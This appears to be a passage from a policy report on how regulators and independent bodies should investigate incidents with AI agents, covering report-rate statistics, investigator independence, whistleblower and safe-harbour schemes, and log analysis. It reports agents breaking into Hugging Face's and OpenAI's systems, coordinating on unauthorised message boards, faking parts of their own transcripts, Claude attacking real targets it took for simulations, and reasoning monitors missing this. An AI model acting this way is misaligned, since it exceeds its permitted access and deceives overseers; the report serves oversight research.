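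A single event can also justify a full investigation, but only if it meets one of the criteria in the table. For example, an agent's attempt to disable a hospital's alarms would qualify if the agent still has access to them.

### An invented comparison of two versions

Suppose the old version of the dental purchasing agent has 12 reports of unapproved orders in 3 million tasks, and the new version has 15 in 1 million. The old version has 4 reports per million tasks and the new one has 15, so the new version's reported rate is 3.75 times as high. The regulator needs to know whether chance could explain the difference.

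The conditional binomial test takes the total of 27 reports as given and asks how they would divide if both versions produced reports at the same rate. The new version did 1 million of the 4 million tasks, so each report would have a 25% chance of coming from it. It should have about 7 of the 27 reports, and it has 15. The probability of 15 or more is

P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(27, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(27−k), summed from k = 15 to 27, ≈ 0.0007

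or about 1 in 1,500. Counting equally unlikely results in the other direction makes it about 1 in 900. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The same method gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, which runs from about 1.6 to 8.8, so the size of the increase is much less certain than its existence.

The 2015 audit found that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, did not consistently work out what its data would look like without a defect, so it could not tell random variation from a real signal.

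The test assumes that the reports describe separate events. If six of the new version's 15 reports were about the same order, the new version would have only ten events, and the probability would rise from 0.07% to about 3%. A regulator that compares thousands of pairs of versions will also find some striking differences by chance. In 3,000 comparisons, it could expect up to two differences as extreme as the original one.

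Even a correct test shows only that the rate of *reports* has changed. That rate is the true rate of incidents multiplied by the share of incidents that people report. The table shows two ways the same 27 reports could arise even if the new version is no worse.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reports | 12 | 15 |
| Reports per million tasks | 4 | 15 |
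| **If reporting changed:** actual incidents | 60 | 20 |
| Share reported | 20% | 75% |
| Incidents per million tasks | 20 | 20 |
| **If the work changed:** purchases | 300,000 | 375,000 |
| Reports per million purchases | 40 | 40 |

Reporting could improve this much if the new version came with a button for disputing an order, or if a newspaper had just covered the problem. But better reporting alone can't explain the increase if customers had already reported more than 27% of the old version's incidents, because even complete reporting of the new version's incidents would then have multiplied the rate by less than 3.75. If some practices still use the old version, the regulator can also check whether reports about it rose at the same time.

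A better check is to look for incidents that nobody reported. The developer could search all its logs for a pattern, such as an order five times the practice's usual size followed by a cancellation. Anthropic's review of its test runs shows that a large search is feasible. Reading a random sample of tasks by hand would not work, because at 20 incidents per million tasks, a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.2 incidents. The developer has to search both versions' logs in the same way, or the search itself will bias the comparison.

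In this invented case, the regulator should ask for the number of purchases and a log search within ten working days, rather than close the inquiry or announce that the new version is worse. If the difference remains after both checks, the case meets the criteria for a full investigation.

### When there are no reports

Developers often say that a fault hasn't recurred since they fixed it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the fault has had to recur. If each of *n* independent tasks has probability *p* of an incident, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound of the 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05. For small *p*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

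Suppose the developer fixes the purchasing agent and then sees no reports in 100,000 tasks. The upper bound is 30 per million, twice the reported rate before the fix, so the fix may have had no effect. The bound falls to 15 per million after 200,000 tasks without a report, and to the old version's 4 per million after 750,000.

All these figures are bounds on the rate of reports. If customers report only one incident in five, the bound on actual incidents after 750,000 tasks is 20 per million. The tasks must also be independent. If a practice's agent buys the same gloves from the same page 10,000 times, it has had little chance to make the mistakes an unfamiliar page might cause, so the true uncertainty is much larger than the rule indicates.

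For example, Waymo responded to the latest inquiry into its school bus fix by saying it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but nobody can use it to bound the rate of violations without knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars met in that time. Citations also leave out any violations that nobody recorded.

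### Better measures of exposure

Unlike a mile, a task has no fixed length, because the developer decides where one task ends and the next begins. If an update makes each purchase count as three tasks (a search, a comparison and a payment) instead of one, the incident rate per task falls by two-thirds even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

Counting *actions of one type* avoids much of this problem. For unapproved orders, the natural unit is a submitted purchase, including any that the card's limit blocked. For lost data it would be a deletion, and for leaks a message sent outside the company. The count comes from the tool's records, so the supplier or the bank can check it. It can still be misleading if an agent retries a failed order twenty times, so the regulator should ask for a separate count of retries.

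*Hours with a given permission* are useful for measuring exposure to faults that are not tied to a particular task, such as the PocketOS agent's use of a powerful token. The number of hours during which agents could reach such a token is a better measure of exposure to that risk than the number of deletions they were supposed to carry out. A thousand agents with that access for ten hours each have 10,000 hours of exposure. However, idle agents also add hours, so a developer could lower its rate by leaving agents switched on overnight. Counting only the hours in which agents were working would prevent this.

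A third option is to count *encounters* with the situation that causes trouble. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus, which is a much better basis for a rate than miles on empty motorways. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations by then. These two numbers shouldn't be combined into a rate, because the encounters are national and the violations come from one city. Encounters are harder to count for agents, because someone would have to recognise every web page that mixes up boxes and cases, including the ones the agent read correctly.

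The regulator should choose the unit before it asks for the figures. If two units are plausible, it can ask for figures in both and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Opening too many cases and closing them too early

Every unnecessary inquiry takes staff away from another case. NHTSA's defects office grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 a year from 2015 to 2017. Informal talks also led to recalls, so the flat count doesn't prove waste, but a new regulator should not assume that hiring alone will produce more investigations.

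Tesla's Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, shows how long a mild case can take to evaluate. NHTSA opened an evaluation in January 2025 after 16 incidents in customer-owned cars. According to Electrek, it eventually found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026, after 15 months, with *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). According to Carscoops, the agency cited the incidents' low frequency and severity, and noted that a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions had led to an incident.

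Opening that case was reasonable, since the feature was available on about 2.6 million cars and nobody knew how hard they might hit something. Closing it was also sound, although the low severity is a better reason than the low rate, because owners who scrape a bollard may not tell anyone and "a fraction of 1%" could mean anything from a handful of incidents to tens of thousands. The main drawback was that the case took 15 months, and a regulator could probably get session counts and damage claims for an agent much sooner.

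Closing a case too early, or never opening it, can do far more harm. In 2007 NHTSA did not pursue a fault in General Motors ignition switches that was later linked to more than 110 deaths. According to Automotive Fleet's account of the 2015 audit, the agency's investigations office had eight people to screen complaints and 16 investigators, and it did not verify that manufacturers' reports of injuries and deaths were complete.

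A fix can tempt investigators to close a case too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) opened an earlier inquiry into Waymo after 22 reports of unexpected driving. The agency closed it after 14 months and two recalls, as Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) describes. The school bus case has been harder to close. Waymo completed its software update on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date, so the agency would have missed them if it had closed the case that day. In November 2026 it opened a recall query to find out why incidents had continued after the update. Those later incidents could all have happened before March, in which case Waymo's statement about citations would also be true.

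Since the two errors differ so much in their consequences, a regulator should require less evidence to open a case when the plausible harm is greater. It can wait for a pattern of unapproved glove orders, but it should open a case on one credible report about an agent that can delete hospital records, and accept that many such cases will come to nothing. It could limit the work on these cases by asking only for the items due within ten working days and closing the case if the answers are reassuring and other records support them.

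A regulator also needs to know how often it gets these decisions wrong. Once a year it could take a random sample of the reports it set aside and have different staff investigate them fully. If several involve serious faults, its criteria for investigating are too strict.

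## Choosing who investigates and protecting those who speak

After the Hugging Face incident, which arose during OpenAI's internal testing, OpenAI investigated itself and then invited in three outside researchers for six days. Senators, House members and state attorneys general started their own inquiries. No independent accident investigator took part, because the United States doesn't have one for AI.

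The table compares the four main arrangements.

| | Company alone | Outsiders it invites | Enforcing regulator | Independent safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Expertise | Best on its own system | High, but few people have it | Varies; often relies on the company's answers | Grows with each case; can borrow specialists |
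| Speed | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Months or years | Often a year or more, with basic facts sooner |
| Independence | None | Partial, since the company can refuse access next time | Independent of the company, but not of its own past decisions | Highest |
| What the public learns | What the company publishes | Findings, usually with redactions | Formal documents, often with gaps | A full report with recommendations |

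### The company on its own

A company can start investigating immediately, because it has the logs and employs the people who built the agent. Anthropic published its account of three intrusions by Claude, all during cybersecurity tests, a week after it began searching its records.

Anthropic later corrected that account. In July it had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Its first search had also missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth intrusion. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling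 material for METR, the non-profit evaluator.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but no outsider could have made it, because only Anthropic had all the transcripts. The first explanation was also more comfortable for a company that sells the model. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company check, though it doesn't show bad faith.

Two members of Congress complained that evidence was missing from OpenAI's account of its own incident. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley wrote that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. Representative Casar told OpenAI that it had failed to release the logs he had asked for.

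### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms in detail. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days in its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they published on 26 August.

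The agreement limited them to seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
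- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went;
- OpenAI's own investigation and the fixes it planned.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts came from the last seven days. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the relevant software on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for a study of that attack, but a study of why the agents behaved this way would also need to cover the time before and after. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

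The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. Cotra told the Times that the team did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until its last day. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a much poorer account.

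OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it supplied computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the agreement, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning traces. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The limits on scope probably kept more information from the public than the redactions did.

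Investigators who depend on companies for future invitations have a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks them to be. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although METR stood by its conclusions.

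Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the researchers any information and why it had given them data from such a short period. His letter gives the period as one week, which is accurate for most of the transcripts, but the formal scope was 18 days.

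OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent, and METR praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. The critics are right about the limits, but the public would know much less without the report, which revealed that agents had faked parts of their own logs.

### The agreements with Anthropic

A month before publishing, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. OpenAI provided transcripts and conversations with staff, but not the main model or the training data.

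Anthropic's later terms came closer. In September 2026 it announced an agreement for METR to spend eight weeks investigating Anthropic's four intrusions, with an extension if both sides agree. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

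These terms do not guarantee that outsiders can check the findings. In November, separately from its investigation of the intrusions, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

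His second argument is a serious one for a study of research speed, but it applies less to most incident reports, because an account of how an agent escaped a test seldom helps a competitor train a better model.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to examine its practices, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. Leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing them to external auditors, but the commitment is voluntary and the companies still choose who examines them.

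### The regulator as investigator

A regulator such as NHTSA can investigate without being invited, demand documents, set deadlines and fine a company that ignores them. It can also have a fault corrected as soon as it finds one, which makes it the natural choice to investigate faults like the dental purchasing agent's unapproved orders.

A regulator's power to impose fines makes people careful about what they tell it. An engineer who admits to a regulator that he skipped a test may be giving it evidence for a fine, so the company's lawyers will want to review his answer first. A regulator may also have contributed to the failure by writing a weak rule or closing an earlier case too soon, as NHTSA did with General Motors' ignition switches. In that case, it is poorly suited to investigate its own role.

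### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The United States deals with both problems in transport by giving accident investigation to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the Department of Transportation and its regulators. The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents and selected accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. It cannot write safety rules, fine anyone or order a recall.

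Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board can enter an accident site, examine and test wreckage, and inspect records. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI leads if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime.

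The board could not employ an expert on every aircraft engine, so it uses the *party system*. It invites organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved to become parties and lend it technical specialists. After an air crash, the parties might include the airline, the aircraft's maker, the engine's maker and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, also takes part. The specialists work in groups under the board's investigators to gather and check facts. Parties may propose findings, but they do not write the analysis or vote on the cause. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants from these roles.

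A company could use its place in the investigation to protect itself. The board can remove a party that breaks the rules, as it did in 2018 after Tesla published its own account of a fatal Autopilot crash on a California motorway while the board was still investigating. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The board could still demand evidence from the company after it was no longer a party.

At the end of an investigation, the board publishes a report with a probable cause and recommendations. The transportation secretary must reply formally to recommendations addressed to the department, but nobody has to carry them out. The board cannot fine people, so they may speak more freely to its investigators. It also has no past enforcement of its own to defend when it criticises a regulator.

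A company can ignore a safety board's recommendations. In September 2017, after the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the National Transportation Safety Board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to keep driver assistance from working in conditions it was not designed for, and to develop better ways to detect an inattentive driver. The other five replied, but Tesla still had not done so in early 2020. NHTSA obtained a recall over driver attention more than six years after the recommendation. A safety board therefore works best alongside a regulator that can act on its findings.

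Federal law also bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. In practice the bar covers the board's analysis and its finding of probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports. A crash victim can use the car's recorded speed but has to prove what caused the crash without relying on the board's finding. This gives companies some protection without hiding the facts from people who were hurt.

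### The British division of work

In their 2022 framework for Britain's transport department, Arnold and Perren divide investigations of automated vehicles among three bodies. A regulator checks whether a vehicle meets the safety claims its approval was based on, and can impose sanctions. The police investigate offences by people, such as the driver of another car. Independent inspectors look for causes without assigning blame, as Britain's air, marine and rail investigators already do. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for such inspectors.

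The police, the regulator and the inspectors may all investigate the same incident at once. If the purchasing agent bought forty cases of gloves because of hidden text on a supplier's page, the police would look for the person who planted the text, the regulator would ask whether the seller had met its duties, and the inspectors would ask why the agent followed the text. All three would want the same logs, so somebody has to decide who copies them first.

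Arnold and Perren expect the manufacturer, with the operator's help, to do most of the causal analysis in the regulator's inquiries. This is realistic because the manufacturer understands the software best, but it reintroduces the weaknesses of self-investigation. The independent inspectors would have their own powers to collect evidence and interview people. Arnold and Perren suggest that the inspectors investigate individual collisions directly at first, then put more effort into patterns across many events as data accumulate.

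### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a review board for computer security, with much weaker powers. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were government officials and specialists from private companies who also had other jobs. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

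The Cyber Safety Review Board still produced useful work. Its third and last report, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, but a company that expected such criticism might well refuse to cooperate in future.

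The board was also easy to stop, since Congress had never given it a statute of its own. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. The NTSB has its own statute and a permanent staff, so it would be much harder to shut down in the middle of an investigation.

### The case for a federal AI investigator

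Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create an agency like the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate serious AI incidents. They made the case in The Guardian in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They argue that no federal agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened in an incident like the one involving Hugging Face. As far as they know, everyone who examined that incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The agency they propose could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

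The strongest practical objection to a new agency is that few people could do the work. METR's three researchers needed help from nine at OpenAI, and the volume of data forced them to rely on AI for much of their analysis. Companies can usually pay these specialists more than a government can. The party system would help, because the agency could borrow specialists from the developer, the scaffold's maker and the affected company. But no company should supply all the experts on a case, and the agency might compete with METR for staff.

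Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, answers that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Arnold and Llerena would protect certain confidential information by law. This would let investigators read more than they could publish, but it wouldn't settle how much they should publish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so the public shouldn't have to rely on experts' private judgement. Reports about agents therefore need to include more of the evidence than a report on a metal fatigue test, where readers can accept a short summary because engineers agree on how to do the test.

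Duplicate investigations are already a problem. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* lists Hawley's inquiry, 23 questions from House Democrats, demands from 15 states to preserve evidence, and a broader inquiry by 42 attorneys general. Arnold and Llerena would give one agency priority. That would reduce duplication among federal agencies but could not stop inquiries by Congress or the states, though a trusted factual report might persuade some of them to ask fewer questions.

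The last objection is that there are too few comparable events. The NTSB handles well over a thousand aviation accidents a year and has learned over decades what to look for. Developers disclosed about 30 agent cases in four months of 2026, ranging from a false police tip to a mass break-in. An agency with so few cases might sit idle or draw broad lessons from one odd event.

But some of the cases are similar. The intrusions by Claude and by Gemini both happened in exercises run or built by an outside firm, on machines that had internet access by mistake. An investigator with access to both companies, unlike one invited by a single company, could compare the setups and ask why nobody had checked the connection. By May 2026, METR had also documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions. A small agency could investigate a few serious cases a year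 and study the rest together, much as Arnold and Perren suggest for vehicles.

Arnold and Llerena would also limit the agency to incidents that meet clear triggers. A fault that makes purchasing agents overpay by £2,000 would probably not qualify, and a regulator could handle it. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems should qualify even if it does little damage, because the public has no other reliable way to learn what happened.

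In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to security audits by firms that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Blumenthal's bill would also require independent audits. Audits might prevent some incidents, but an auditor who approved a company's safeguards should not investigate why they failed.

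### Confidential reports from individuals

Investigators can examine only the incidents they know about, and employees often learn of them first. Blumenthal's letter includes a quote from Time magazine in which an OpenAI staff member says that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in aviation have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go straight to the FAA, which could punish the reporters. NASA removes names and other identifying details and returns the form's identification strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, as the software company TinyFish explains. The strip proves that the person reported in time.

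The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations if the person reported within ten days, though it can still find that a violation took place. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. TinyFish contrasts this with SAFE, a newer disclosure scheme in which reports go to the alliance that runs it. SAFE lists removing identities as a principle but has not yet put it into practice, and it offers companies no formal legal protection.

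An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could accept reports from engineers, contractors and testers without their employer's permission. The body that receives the reports should have no power to fine anyone and no contracts with developers. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft. Perhaps a dozen people know how one unreleased model behaved on one night, so removing an engineer's name might not hide who she is. The body could wait until it has several similar reports and publish them together, though it would need a faster route for anything still causing harm.

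Employees therefore also need protection if their employer identifies them. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Someone who reports that a purchasing agent is overcharging dentists would have to rely on more general employment law.

### Safe harbour for companies

A company that reports its own failure gives regulators and victims evidence against it. A safe harbour reduces this legal risk for companies that report promptly and candidly. IAPS, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that lawmakers protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also describes a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, in which developers would pay in advance and get the money back gradually as they took part in good faith.

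A law that protects only the act of reporting prevents anyone from using a company's report against it, but leaves the underlying facts open to investigators and courts. If the law also shields the company from liability for the harm, 1,000 dental practices could lose £2 million between them with no way to recover it. The narrower protection is much easier to defend, and it resembles the limit on using NTSB reports in court.

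The FAA's separate programme for companies is one possible model for deciding which disclosures to protect. An airline can avoid a fine for a violation if it tells the FAA before the agency learns of it elsewhere, stops the violation immediately, and makes a lasting fix. The violation must also have been inadvertent, so an airline that knowingly flies with a fault cannot avoid the fine by reporting it later.

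Suppose the company that sells the purchasing agent discovers on Monday that a new version pays suppliers without approval, blocks payments the same day, and tells the regulator on Wednesday. Under rules like the FAA's, it would avoid a fine but still have to refund its customers. If an engineer had warned managers in March and they had kept selling the product until a journalist called in June, the company would get no protection. Cruise would not have qualified either, because it reported the collision but left out the dragging.

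A company that never monitored its agent can truthfully say that the overpayments were inadvertent and that it reported them as soon as it knew, but protecting it would reward its failure to monitor. A regulator could avoid this by offering safe harbour only to companies that keep proper logs and meet a minimum standard of monitoring.

GovAI would combine its proposed pilot of safe harbours with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a duty to plan and carry out fixes. A safe harbour alone would leave only the company's account of an incident. Aviation can be lenient about honest mistakes partly because the NTSB can investigate accidents whether or not anyone confesses.

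A pilot also makes sense because nobody knows how much difference the protection would make. Developers disclosed their 2026 cases without a general safe harbour, and fear of liability may have had little to do with OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. A pilot could require a first notice within ten days of discovery and test whether companies report sooner and whether their reports contain anything investigators would not have found anyway.

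## Finding out what the agent did and why

Once investigators have the logs, they have to work out what the agent did and why. A sensible order is to build a timeline from independent records, sort the logs, write down rival explanations, test those by replaying the incident with one condition changed, and then look for causes in the agent's training and design. The early steps can establish fairly firmly what the agent did, but finding out why takes longer and the answer is usually less certain.

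The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal evaluation. METR's investigators completed the first three steps. They could not replay the incident because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, and their agreement did not cover causes in training. The best examples of the steps they could not take come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic, which have replayed other incidents that arose in testing.

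### Building the timeline

A timeline should start from records that the agent could not write, such as the supplier's and the bank's records for the forty cases of gloves. The agent's own log then fills in what happened between the events in those records. If the log and the other records conflict, the investigator should find out why before going further.

OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.

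| Date in 2026 | Event | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to an internal OpenAI software store, where agents are already leaving each other messages | One transcript; OpenAI's statements |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI investigates and replaces the store with a clean copy | OpenAI's statements |
| 7 July | OpenAI begins launching tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test | OpenAI's statements; transcripts |
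| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards, one of which becomes the main one | Messages and transcripts |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet | Messages and transcripts |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join in | Messages and transcripts; Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons | Transcripts |
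| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents | Hugging Face's account; transcripts |

The last column shows which entries rely on the company's own statements. The clean copy that OpenAI installed on 6 July was a reasonable security measure, but it erased the earlier messages. OpenAI told METR that nothing critical was missing from the days before 7 July, but METR had no way to check this.

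A timeline can rule out some explanations. Agents had been using the main board for just over two days before any of them got into Hugging Face, so they probably didn't set up the board for the break-in. But the order of events can't show that one event caused another.

### Sorting the logs

Nobody can read every log from thousands of agents, so investigators search for the relevant ones, and the search can bias what they find. OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave METR by looking for signs of the intrusion. From those, METR could learn how the attackers behaved, but not how many agents had seen the invitation and ignored it. A later, broader set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main board. With that set, METR could calculate that of 533 agents already active there when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

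METR also tested whether the set was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is large enough to support that claim because, by the rule of three, if every message has a match, the true share without one is probably below 3%. But many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it could see only a little over 90% of board activity. Any investigator with two records of the same events can run this check, though it will miss an agent that left no trace in either record.

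METR received the board as 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Its investigators pieced these together into more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. The few others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but its filters against hacking were switched off for the test.

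Some of the results depended on METR's criteria. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones that had worked.

A much larger search has to proceed in stages. After its own test incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The UK institute scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts after its own incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Searches like these are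 good at finding more cases of a known kind of failure, but much less useful for finding kinds that nobody thought to search for.

### AI as a log reader

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. METR gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the logs and picked out passages for people to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

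The agents made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's staff also misread things. Until their third visit, they thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

METR was more worried that its AI readers were credulous. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader reviewed the case for METR and suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the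 message board had approved the change.

METR therefore warned that it might have been too charitable about the agents' deception in its report, or might have exaggerated how well the agents had organised themselves. It also could not rule out that its readers had deliberately deceived it, since they ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. It noticed no such deception, but was not confident that it would have.

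Anthropic's monitoring had the same weakness. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the transcripts of its own test incidents. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this reasoning.

In another experiment, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. This suggests that an investigator could address the problem by having one AI reader judge the actions alone and another judge the full transcript, then giving people the cases on which the two disagree. Using a model from a different developer, as the US guidance of October 2026 recommends, would also help.

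METR still thinks using AI was the right choice, because no one could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. But it has less confidence in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler incidents that people could review themselves.

### Which agent and which step

Researchers are also trying to automate the narrower job of finding where a failed task went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error caused the failure. A method's *step accuracy* is the probability that it picks this step. Its *agent accuracy* is the probability that the step it picks belongs to the agent that made this error, even if it is the wrong step.

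Suppose the dental practice uses one agent to read the stock list, another to compare prices and a third to place orders. The stock agent misreads the list at step 2 and repeats the wrong number at step 6. A method that picks step 6 has found the right agent but the wrong step. An investigator who started at step 6 might look for a fault in how the agents pass on messages and never check how the stock agent reads the list.

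*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had already marked the decisive error in each log. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

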